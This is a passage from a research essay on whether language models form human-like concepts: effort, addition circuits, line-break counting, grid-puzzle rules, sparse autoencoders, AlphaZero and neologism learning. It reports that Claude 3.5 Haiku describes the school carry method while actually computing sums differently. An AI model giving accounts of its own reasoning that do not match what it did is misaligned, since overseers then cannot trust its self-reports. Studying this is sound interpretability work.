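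Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Lawsen's explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still started failing at around eight disks, and it wrote fewer tokens per request on the puzzles it couldn't solve. This suggests that the length of the full solution isn't the whole problem, although runs that fail early contain only opening requests, which may need less reasoning. When two copies of the model worked together, they kept writing at length even as they moved disks back and forth without making progress. If the shorter reasoning came from a stable judgement that large puzzles weren't worth the tokens, it should have appeared in both setups.

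The remark about not making the answer too long is the closest any model in these experiments comes to mentioning how much computation a task takes. It could reflect an estimate of the full answer's length, or a habit copied from people, who often write out the start of a pattern and leave the rest to the reader. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could change only the limit stated in the prompt and see whether the model stops somewhere else. They could use the same approach to test how a model responds when its context window seems to be running out. For example, they could tell a model with 100,000 tokens left that it has 5,000. If it then skips checks or leaves work unfinished, the stated limit is the cause, because the real limit hasn't changed.

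Later models don't all reason less on the hardest problems. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens in failed attempts at the easiest level of problems and 73,900 at the hardest. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote less at the hardest level. But in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), four models averaged about 4,000–11,000 tokens on trivial puzzles and about 20,000–61,000 on the hardest, while GPT-5's accuracy fell from 84% to 6%. Perhaps this is because a model can run out of ideas in advanced maths but usually has another move to try in a puzzle.

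The length of a model's reasoning can also track how much work a task needs. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that on problems GPT-5.2 needed reasoning to solve, its reasoning grew in proportion to problem size and its accuracy stayed nearly perfect. On simpler tasks that models can do without reasoning, such as finding a maximum, larger inputs didn't lead to longer reasoning. We would see this pattern whether the model estimated the work in advance or just kept working until it finished.

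### Is the work worth the tokens?

The hardest requirement for a concept of effort is that the model weighs effort against benefit. Shenhav and colleagues' formula predicts that people will try harder when more is at stake. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of how much ten language models reason when they divide work between people and AI. All ten used more tokens when accuracy conflicted with people's enjoyment, but nine used fewer when the stakes were high than when they were low. This looks like the opposite of what the formula predicts, but high stakes may also make the choice easier, since accuracy then obviously matters more.

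*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and found that promising payment had no detectable effect on performance. This isn't strong evidence that models ignore benefits, because a model has little use for money and may not treat the promise as a benefit.

A better test would let the model choose between tasks with the same benefit. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) already uses part of this design. It gives models 1,500 pairs of tasks, asks them to choose one from each pair and do it, and records the length of the response. To test for a concept of effort, researchers would also have to make both tasks equally valuable and equally likely to succeed, with one taking 200 tokens and the other 20,000. A model with such a concept should prefer the short task, more strongly when its token budget is tight, and should switch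 if the long task offers enough extra benefit.

A model that imitated people might also prefer short tasks, so some pairs should include short tasks that people put off, like the overdue apology.

The evidence for the three requirements is uneven so far. Steering has changed the length of reasoning in maths, science and code, and trained models adjust to a stated token budget. These results come from different models and may involve different mechanisms, and neither shows a model weighing tokens against a benefit. An experiment could connect them by steering along Sheng and colleagues' direction while a model chooses between a short task and a long one. If the direction changed only how long the model reasoned about the choice, it would look like a stopping signal. If it also changed how much extra reward the model required to take the long task, that would be much better evidence of a concept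 of effort.

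## Where do models divide up a task differently from people?

Yudkowsky expected AI and human concepts to match better when they are about nature than when they are about possible actions. Effort and difficulty are at the far end of his scale, but researchers have studied a few tasks closely enough to test the rest of it. Adding two numbers involves facts that are the same for every thinker, much like facts about electrons. Deciding whether a word will fit on a line requires a model to have some concept of what it can do next. In puzzles made of coloured squares, a model can think in terms of objects, as people do, or in some other terms. These tests are imperfect because neither a sum nor a coloured grid is really part of nature.

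### Adding 36 and 59

A person who adds 36 and 59 on paper starts on the right. 6 and 9 make 15, so they write down 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, arrives at the answer 95. They trained a second network to imitate the model's calculations using 30 million "features", each of which is active on only a few inputs and often responds to something a person can recognize. They then worked out which features contributed to the answer. Because the imitation is imperfect, they treated the result as a hypothesis about the original model, and tested such hypotheses by changing the original's activations.

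Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. On the first, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 fed into a feature for sums near 92. The second used only the last digits, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 fed into one for sums ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

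This method doesn't need a carry. If the sum ends in 5, the candidates are 85, 95, 105 and so on, so any estimate between 90 and 100 is enough to pick out 95. The rough estimate makes the tens digit 9 rather than 8, as the carried 1 does in the school method.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. They traced the answer in that conversation too, and found the same features as before. Nothing in training forces the model's explanation to match its method. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do sums by a different process.

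The last-digit feature also works outside sums. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, so the feature for 6 plus 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes started at minute 6.

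The change from 1995 to 1998 shows that the model uses this distinction, so the distinction counts as a concept. No language seems to have a word for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", but the idea is easy to explain, and most people have memorized the same fact from the addition table. People often estimate sums, but the rough path is less familiar as a way to get an exact answer.

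### Numbers on a dial

Features show which distinctions a model makes, but not how it stores a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters as they added whole numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activation $h$ for a number $a$ roughly follows

$$h\approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

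where $C$ is a table of weights that they fitted to the data. The first term grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair puts the number on a circle, and the circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 36 and 46 have the same position because they have the same last digit. A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalized helix.

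With numbers in this form, a model can add by turning dials. One dial is like a clock face with ten hours, spaced 36 degrees apart. The number 36 is at hour 6, or 216 degrees, and 59 is at hour 9, or 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, so the hand points to 5. A person would carry the full turn as a 1, but this dial doesn't record it. The dial with period 100 and the steadily growing term track the size of the answer.

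To check that the models use this structure, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the new number's activation with the helix's approximation of the original number's activation. In GPT-J, this raised the score for the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying the entire original activation and 6.13 for using a general statistical summary of the same size. A helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no such effect, so the result doesn't come from using a very flexible curve.

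The helix is a strange way to store a number, but it distinguishes numbers in ways people do, by whether they are odd or even, by their last digit and by their size. Its periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 also fit the decimal system. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 partly for that reason, but 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the data. A mind that had learned arithmetic from binary numerals would have little reason to single out a period of 10, so the similarity to human distinctions may come as much from how people write numbers as from the numbers themselves.

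*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B handles hours, days and months by adding in base 10 and then converting the sum to fit the cycle. To find the day six days after Friday, it would add 5 (for Friday) and 6 to get 11, then convert 11 to Thursday. Many people would instead go back one day from Friday.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* had already described a split between approximate size and properties such as whether the answer is even. But *Close enough?* (2026) reviews several accounts, including one in which models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, which is closer to the school method. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that models with similar representations of numbers can still differ fundamentally in the functional structure they have learned, so two models can use different methods even when they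 share the same concepts.

### A carry of 1.51

Some models do seem to have something like a carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so when it writes a digit it hasn't yet written anything for the columns on the right, and it has to estimate what they will contribute. They define this contribution, which they call the carry potential, as

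$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\dots$$

where $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ is the sum for the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds digit, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The correct carry is the whole number below that, which is 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model makes a noisy estimate of Φ and rounds it down. If so, its mistakes should cluster where Φ is close to a whole number. An overestimate of 0.05 does no harm when Φ is 0.5, but when Φ is 0.97 it adds a false carry and makes the digit one too high. They report that the model's mistakes follow this pattern. A child who forgets to carry has no particular reason to forget more often when Φ is close to a whole number.

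The evidence for the carry potential comes from probes, maps of activations (mostly in the last layer), and where the errors fall. This is weaker evidence than the patching experiments on the helix. But if this account is right, the model uses a continuous quantity where people use a carry of 0, 1 or 2, which is a small example of the kind of difference Yudkowsky had in mind. Someone who assumed that the model used the human carry would predict the wrong mistakes.

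### Room left on a line

Old emails, court rulings and scanned articles often break their lines at a fixed width. A person writing on paper can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only tokens, and its input doesn't include how many characters each token has or where the margin is. Even so, by the third line of a text, Claude 3.5 Haiku puts line breaks in the right places with high probability, for widths from 20 to 140 characters.

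Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how a model decides when to start a new line. In one of their examples, lines can have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which takes up ten characters with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit and the model should start a new line.

The list of numbers that the model looks up for each token contains information about the token's length. In the first layer, several attention heads use this to estimate the number of characters since the last line break. In effect, they multiply the number of tokens by four, which is about the average length, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's estimate is crude, but their sum is much more accurate, and heads in the second layer refine it further.

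The model stores the character count as a position along a twisting curve in six dimensions. Ten features cover this curve, each active over a range of counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activates both. The ranges get wider as the count grows, as also happens when animals perceive numbers.

The model also needs the line width, which it stores at each line break as a similar count for the preceding line. Other attention heads compare the two counts. They rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and they respond most strongly when the current line is nearly full. A single head would respond much the same to 5 characters remaining as to 17, but several heads with different offsets can distinguish these cases.

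Finally, the model compares the room left with the length of the word it is about to write. It stores these two quantities in almost perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

The researchers tested this account by removing the directions that carry the character count, and the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" example with other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line, as did changing the amount of room left.

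One test worked like an optical illusion. In files that record changes to computer code, the characters "@@" can mark a sensible place to start counting. The researchers noticed that some of the counting heads respond to "@@" in these files, so they inserted it into ordinary prose without making the line longer. The heads responded to it there too, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of those that seriously disrupted the prediction were related to code.

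The model has a concept that people also use, the room left on a line. This is a closer match than Yudkowsky's scale would suggest for a concept about possible actions, but the explanation is fairly simple. Line breaks in the training text follow a rule about characters and widths, so no other quantity would predict them as well. The model differs from people in how it gets its information, as Stephen Fowler's comment about sensors would suggest, and this leads to different mistakes. It can misjudge the width of a line because the line contains "@@", which a person would not do.

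The mechanism also tracks how much of a limited resource is left. It compares the characters used with the width of a line, which is the same kind of calculation as comparing the tokens used with a token budget, so a transformer can clearly do it. But token budgets are much rarer in training text than line breaks.

### Cells or objects

Models could succeed at the third task in more than one way. ConceptARC is a set of 480 visual puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models for the rule as well as the final grid. The models received each grid as rows of digits, with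 a digit for each colour. The researchers compared them with data from people who had solved the same puzzles as pictures.

They sorted the rules by hand. An "unintended" rule fits all the examples but doesn't use the concept that the puzzle is about, and an "incorrect" rule doesn't even fit the examples. These are the results for models that could also write and run Python code:

| | Correct grids | Of these: intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
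|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 did slightly better than people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was unintended or incorrect, compared with about 7% for people. Leaving out the unclear human rules raises the human figure to about 9%, which narrows the gap a little.

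In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but only because of which digits happened to stand for which colours. In another puzzle, about stacked shapes, Claude picked the shape whose cells filled the smallest share of the space around it. This works because the bottom shape is partly hidden, but it fails when a sparse shape is on top.

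People's rules contained words such as "object", "shape" and "square" much more often than the models' rules, which tended to refer to cells, rows and values. Some of the models' rules were still close to the human concept. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. That is a reasonable way to define "outside" if you can only check one cell at a time. Classifying the rules therefore took some judgement. When four people independently classified a sample, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

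The difference may arise partly because the models read digits while the people saw pictures. People given rows of digits might also look for patterns in the numbers, though Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. When they gave o3 pictures instead, its accuracy fell to 29.2%, and 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, so the digits may not be the whole explanation. But o3 could use Python to turn a picture back into numbers, and it often misread the pictures, which can also lead to a strange rule.

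It seems the models can divide a grid into either objects or cells, but use cells where a person would nearly always use objects. In its attempts with text, o3 gave the intended rule at least once for 86% of the puzzles. The choice of rule also varied between attempts: when the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

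All this assumes that the rules describe what the models did. The researchers checked this by comparing each rule with its grid, and for o3's text answers the two matched 98% of the time. But a rule can match the answer and still be a false account of how the model got there, as with Claude's story about carrying the 1, which matches its answer of 95. The puzzle rules are somewhat better evidence, because the models had to write the rule before the grid and many of the rules are too odd to have been copied from a standard human explanation.

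Reasoning models have since passed human accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a better-known and harder set of puzzles of the same kind, but accuracy doesn't show what rules they use. Beger and colleagues didn't classify the rules of any newer models, but in a preliminary test on GPT-5.2 they replaced the ten digits that stand for colors with symbols such as "&" and "#". Average accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Writing red as "&" instead of "2" shouldn't matter to someone who thinks in terms of objects, so the drop suggests that GPT-5.2 still depended on the digits, although some of it may come from the symbols being an unusual way to write a grid.

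Objects are among the most basic human concepts of the physical world, but the models relied on them less consistently than Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on the space left on a line. Yudkowsky expected the opposite order. These few cases are weak evidence against his scale, but they suggest that the form of the input and the demands of training may matter more than whether a concept is about nature or action.

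### Unfamiliar methods and untranslatable concepts

People can understand the concepts in all of these cases. The models use methods that most people don't, but the researchers could describe every step in words or ordinary mathematics. A concept would be untranslatable if every description of it were too long for a person to use.

In one puzzle, o3 had to extract a single copy of a repeated pattern. Its rule was a five-step procedure that removed the background, found the shortest repeating unit in each row, trimmed the rows, and then did much the same from top to bottom. The rule worked on the examples, and a patient reader can follow it, but it takes a paragraph to explain what a person would say in a few words. This resembles the very long translations that Wentworth had in mind, except that here the model gave the long description of something people can describe briefly. The reverse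 would be more worrying, because people could then need pages to write down a concept that was simple for the model.

There's good reason to suspect that researchers found these cases because they could describe them. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are a biased sample. Gurnee and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that models do well and that researchers can easily vary with a program, and line widths are ideal for this. The ConceptARC study is even more restricted, because the researchers asked for rules in plain language. If a model had used a rule that no sentence could express, its answer would have been misleading or unclear.

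Even where the helix worked, it did worse than the general statistical summary when GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5 or divide by 5, so the model's representations of numbers probably have structure that the helix doesn't capture. That structure might be simple or very hard to describe.

The line-break study is also the best evidence on the other side, because the researchers didn't start with the right description. They first probed for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and made little progress. They got further with features that a network had learned without being told what to look for. Dozens of these seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart until they tested them on text with controlled widths. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on other models, reports that automatically generated labels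 often miss what such features do in counting. A concept can therefore look mysterious for a long time and then turn out to have a simple description, so failing to interpret a feature is weak evidence that it is alien.

The same reasoning applies to the three quarters of prompts that gave no satisfying insight. Some of those failures surely come from the tools. For example, the tracing method treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't explain why a model attends to one word rather than another. Other failures could occur because the model uses concepts that have no short human description, and nobody knows how many do. To find out, researchers could pick prompts at random and investigate each failure until they knew its cause, or they could search for unnamed concepts directly, as they have with the chess program AlphaZero.

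## How could researchers find a concept that has no human name?

Researchers can't use an ordinary probe to search directly for an unnamed concept, because they can't label examples of a quantity they haven't thought of. A probe for a familiar concept can also seem to succeed when the model is using a different one. Suppose a model sorts tasks by the number of tokens it expects to waste, calculated as the task's length in tokens multiplied by its chance of failure. A task of 8,000 tokens with a 20% chance of failure would have an expected waste of 1,600 tokens. Long tasks and risky tasks both tend to score high on this quantity, so a probe for length and a probe for failure would both work fairly well. A researcher might conclude that the model represents length and risk separately, and miss the single quantity it uses.

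AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) still found that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network. This is good evidence that very different learners can arrive at the same concepts. But the probes tested only for concepts from human chess, so they couldn't show what else the network had learned.

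In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write that researchers like finding human-like things in networks and tend to trust the names they give them. In 2017, OpenAI reported a single unit whose activity tracked sentiment fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, to remind people that it probably differs from what they mean by sentiment. A direction that a researcher calls "effort" may also differ from what people mean by effort.

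### A dictionary learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns, without needing labels, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary has to be large because networks seem to represent many more features than an activation has numbers, so each number contributes to several unrelated features. For Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, a typical dictionary has 73,728 features for an activation of 2,304 numbers.

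The autoencoder computes

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first formula turns the activation $h$ into a long list $f$, with one value for each feature. The function σ sets most of these values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the second formula adds up the directions of the active features, in proportion to their values, to get an approximation $\hat h$. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

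$$\text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises using many features at once. $S$ can be the number of active features or the sum of their values, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Instead of using this penalty, some designs keep only a fixed number of the largest values.

These formulas don't refer to any human concept. So if a model represented the tokens it expected to waste, the dictionary could contain a feature for this as well as one for baseball.

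### Where the human words come in

The features have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers usually read the texts that activate it most strongly, or ask a language model to do so. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a common procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy the description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to guess which ones did. The feature's score was the share of correct guesses.

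This procedure can give a high score to the wrong label. Suppose a feature is active only on calculations that the model is about to get wrong. All 15 texts would contain calculations, so the description would probably be something like "arithmetic". The 50 inactive texts are chosen at random, so few of them would contain arithmetic, and the second copy could sort the texts almost perfectly. But the label would omit what was unusual about the feature. A better test would include calculations on which the feature is inactive.

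Evaluations of whole dictionaries have a similar bias. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines a dictionary's quality as how well its directions match "semantically meaningful features", and one of the standard tests it describes uses attributes such as language and profession. A feature for a concept with no human name can't raise the score on such a test, even if the model uses it heavily.

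Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the features as probes without known labels. For labels, they used tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with words such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on most posts with a given tag and on few others, and kept the best 50 matches. This is more careful than asking a language model to guess the labels, but it discards every feature that doesn't match a tag.

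### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before anyone labels its features, and that choice affects which features they find. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with pictures of coloured shapes. If there are three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two features. A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both describe the pictures perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the second because it uses fewer features at a time. A large dictionary may therefore contain "blue square" even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

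Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the approximation improved, the smaller dictionary had lacked some of the information in those features. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already contained that information, and the added features duplicated it. They found both kinds of features. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary of 768 had nothing close to it.

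They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features, to see whether those features had parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions.

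A feature with no obvious name may be a combination of things that have names. Someone who had never heard of Einstein might find a feature that combines German physics, fame and the letter E very strange. Before calling a feature alien, a researcher should check whether a smaller dictionary divides it into familiar parts. Two dictionaries can approximate the model's activations equally well but break them into different units, so she should also intervene on the model to test which units it uses. If changing only the "blue" part of its representation of a blue square changes its answers about colour but not about shape, the model probably represents colour and shape separately.

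### Do trained features beat random ones?

Korznikov and colleagues first tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations, each made from about 20 of 3,200 known features. Some features were much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

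If a model considers how much work a task would take only when deciding whether to start, the feature that is its counterpart of effort would be active on a tiny share of tokens. A dictionary trained on ordinary web text could easily miss it.

The researchers then compared normal dictionaries for real language models with partly random ones. In one version, each feature's direction started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 on the labelling test, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. When a single feature had to identify an attribute, such as the topic of a news story, the partly random dictionaries scored 0.69 and the normal ones 0.72. On a test of causal editing, the partly random ones scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. A good edit in that test changes the model's answer about which country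 Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

With tens of thousands of directions, some will match almost any concept by chance. Dictionaries with completely random directions scored lower on causal editing, around 0.6, so training does achieve something. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the tests, not rejecting sparse autoencoders. Given their results, a convincing description isn't enough to show that a feature is one of the model's own concepts.

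AxBench, an earlier benchmark, found that simple methods steer a model better than sparse autoencoders do. Jørgensen and Hansen got a more favourable result. They matched features to Stack Exchange tags and chose the steering strength separately for each feature, which brought their results close to those of LoRA, a form of retraining that takes relatively little compute. Asking the model in the prompt still worked better. So some features do control what their labels describe, but this improvement relied on human tags, which an unnamed concept doesn't have.

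### Chess ideas without names

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used the program's own choices in place of labels. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses it to explore possible continuations. For any position, the search therefore produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction $v$ that separates them:

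$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot h_t^{+}\ge v\cdot h_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t$$

Here $h_t^{+}$ is the network's activation $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $h_t^{-}$ is its activation at the same point in a rejected line. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $v$, leaves most of those values at zero. As written, $v=0$ would satisfy every condition, so in practice the method needs a minimum gap between the two sides of each inequality. For plans meant to avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally.

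To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, researchers used positions where two versions of it disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker.

Many of the resulting directions represented known ideas or applied to a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to a pupil, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained the pupil to copy the teacher's move probabilities on some of those positions, tested it on the rest, and compared it with a pupil trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

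Second, a concept had to be new to people. Schut and colleagues ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They then measured how well each set of directions could reconstruct $v$:

$$\text{novelty}=\text{error with human directions}-\text{error with AlphaZero directions}$$

The researchers kept a concept only if this value was positive for every number of directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

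Neither filter is perfect. Game records show only what grandmasters have played, and a player may understand an idea without getting the chance to use it. The teaching filter would also remove a concept too strange for a weaker network to learn from examples. So the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people, only that some of the learnable ones seem to be new.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts that remained. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

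| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, gains and losses like these imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement would still be statistically significant, but less clearly so.

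The experiment also had no comparison group of players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves, though they think players at this level do that anyway.

One of AlphaZero's concepts is especially hard to put into words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king, and later gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that works only because of that pawn move. In another, it makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice near its own king. The same direction $v$ fits both plans, but Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the plans have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, so people may be able to learn part of a machine's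 concept from examples before anyone can name it.

### A new word for a frozen model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose giving such concepts names. Their method, neologism learning, adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains the model to understand it. They accept that a long description made of existing words might stand in for a missing word, but point out how hard it would be to talk about houses if you had to describe one each time.

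Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, another small model from Google. They added a new token with its own list of numbers, $E_w$, copied at first from an ordinary word such as "single", and froze everything else in the model. Training then adjusted only that list:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \text{average of}\ L(x,y^{+},y^{-})$$

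Here $x$ is a question followed by a request that contains the new word, such as "Give me a ___ answer". The response $y^{+}$ has the property the word should stand for, and $y^{-}$ is the model's usual kind of response. The loss $L$ falls as the model makes $y^{+}$ more likely than $y^{-}$, and more likely than it was before training. Each word had 2,100 training examples, based on 700 questions. Training leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so the word can only bring out abilities the model already has.

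The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant, although none of the examples contained a definition. In one experiment, the new word produced answers of a single sentence, and Gemma's suggested synonyms included "lack". To test this, they put the synonym in place of the new word and asked ordinary questions with the request "Give me a lack answer". Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so the synonym closed

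$$\frac{42.9-15.8}{42.9-1.2}\approx65\%$$

of the gap. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never seen the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because it seems unrelated to people but has the same effect in machines.

The association may be less alien than it seems. A person who received this odd request might guess that the answer should lack something, such as detail. Some other plain words also shortened Gemma's answers. "Text" closed 60% of the gap, though "record" closed none of it. Both models come from Google, so they may have learned the association from similar data.

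Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma 12 questions about each new word, and had Gemini summarise the replies in a longer description. These are some of the results when they replaced the word with the descriptions and synonyms. A figure above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training examples.

| Trained property | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
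| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A description can pass the substitution test without meaning the same thing as the word. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with things like a random word or a string of characters. Such replies are wrong, but so is a confident mistake, which the description doesn't cover. The test shows only that a description has the measured effect, so a researcher would need to compare the answers in other ways to find out whether it means the same thing as the word.

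The bigger limitation is that people chose all seven properties. The results show that a model can often describe a behaviour researchers have trained into a word, but that is different from discovering a concept the model already had. An experiment in the earlier paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim comes closer. They had Gemma score its own responses and trained a new word on the contrast between those with the highest and lowest scores. The researchers chose to ask about quality, but they used Gemma's scores to define what counted as good. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. The effect is modest, but the approach could work for a model's other judgements.

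### A test for a machine counterpart of effort

Researchers could combine these methods to look for whatever does the job of effort in a language model. They would first need tasks on which human strain, tokens and the chance of success come apart more cleanly than they do for proofreading, an olympiad problem and a letter puzzle. Four kinds of task are enough in principle (the ratings here are invented):

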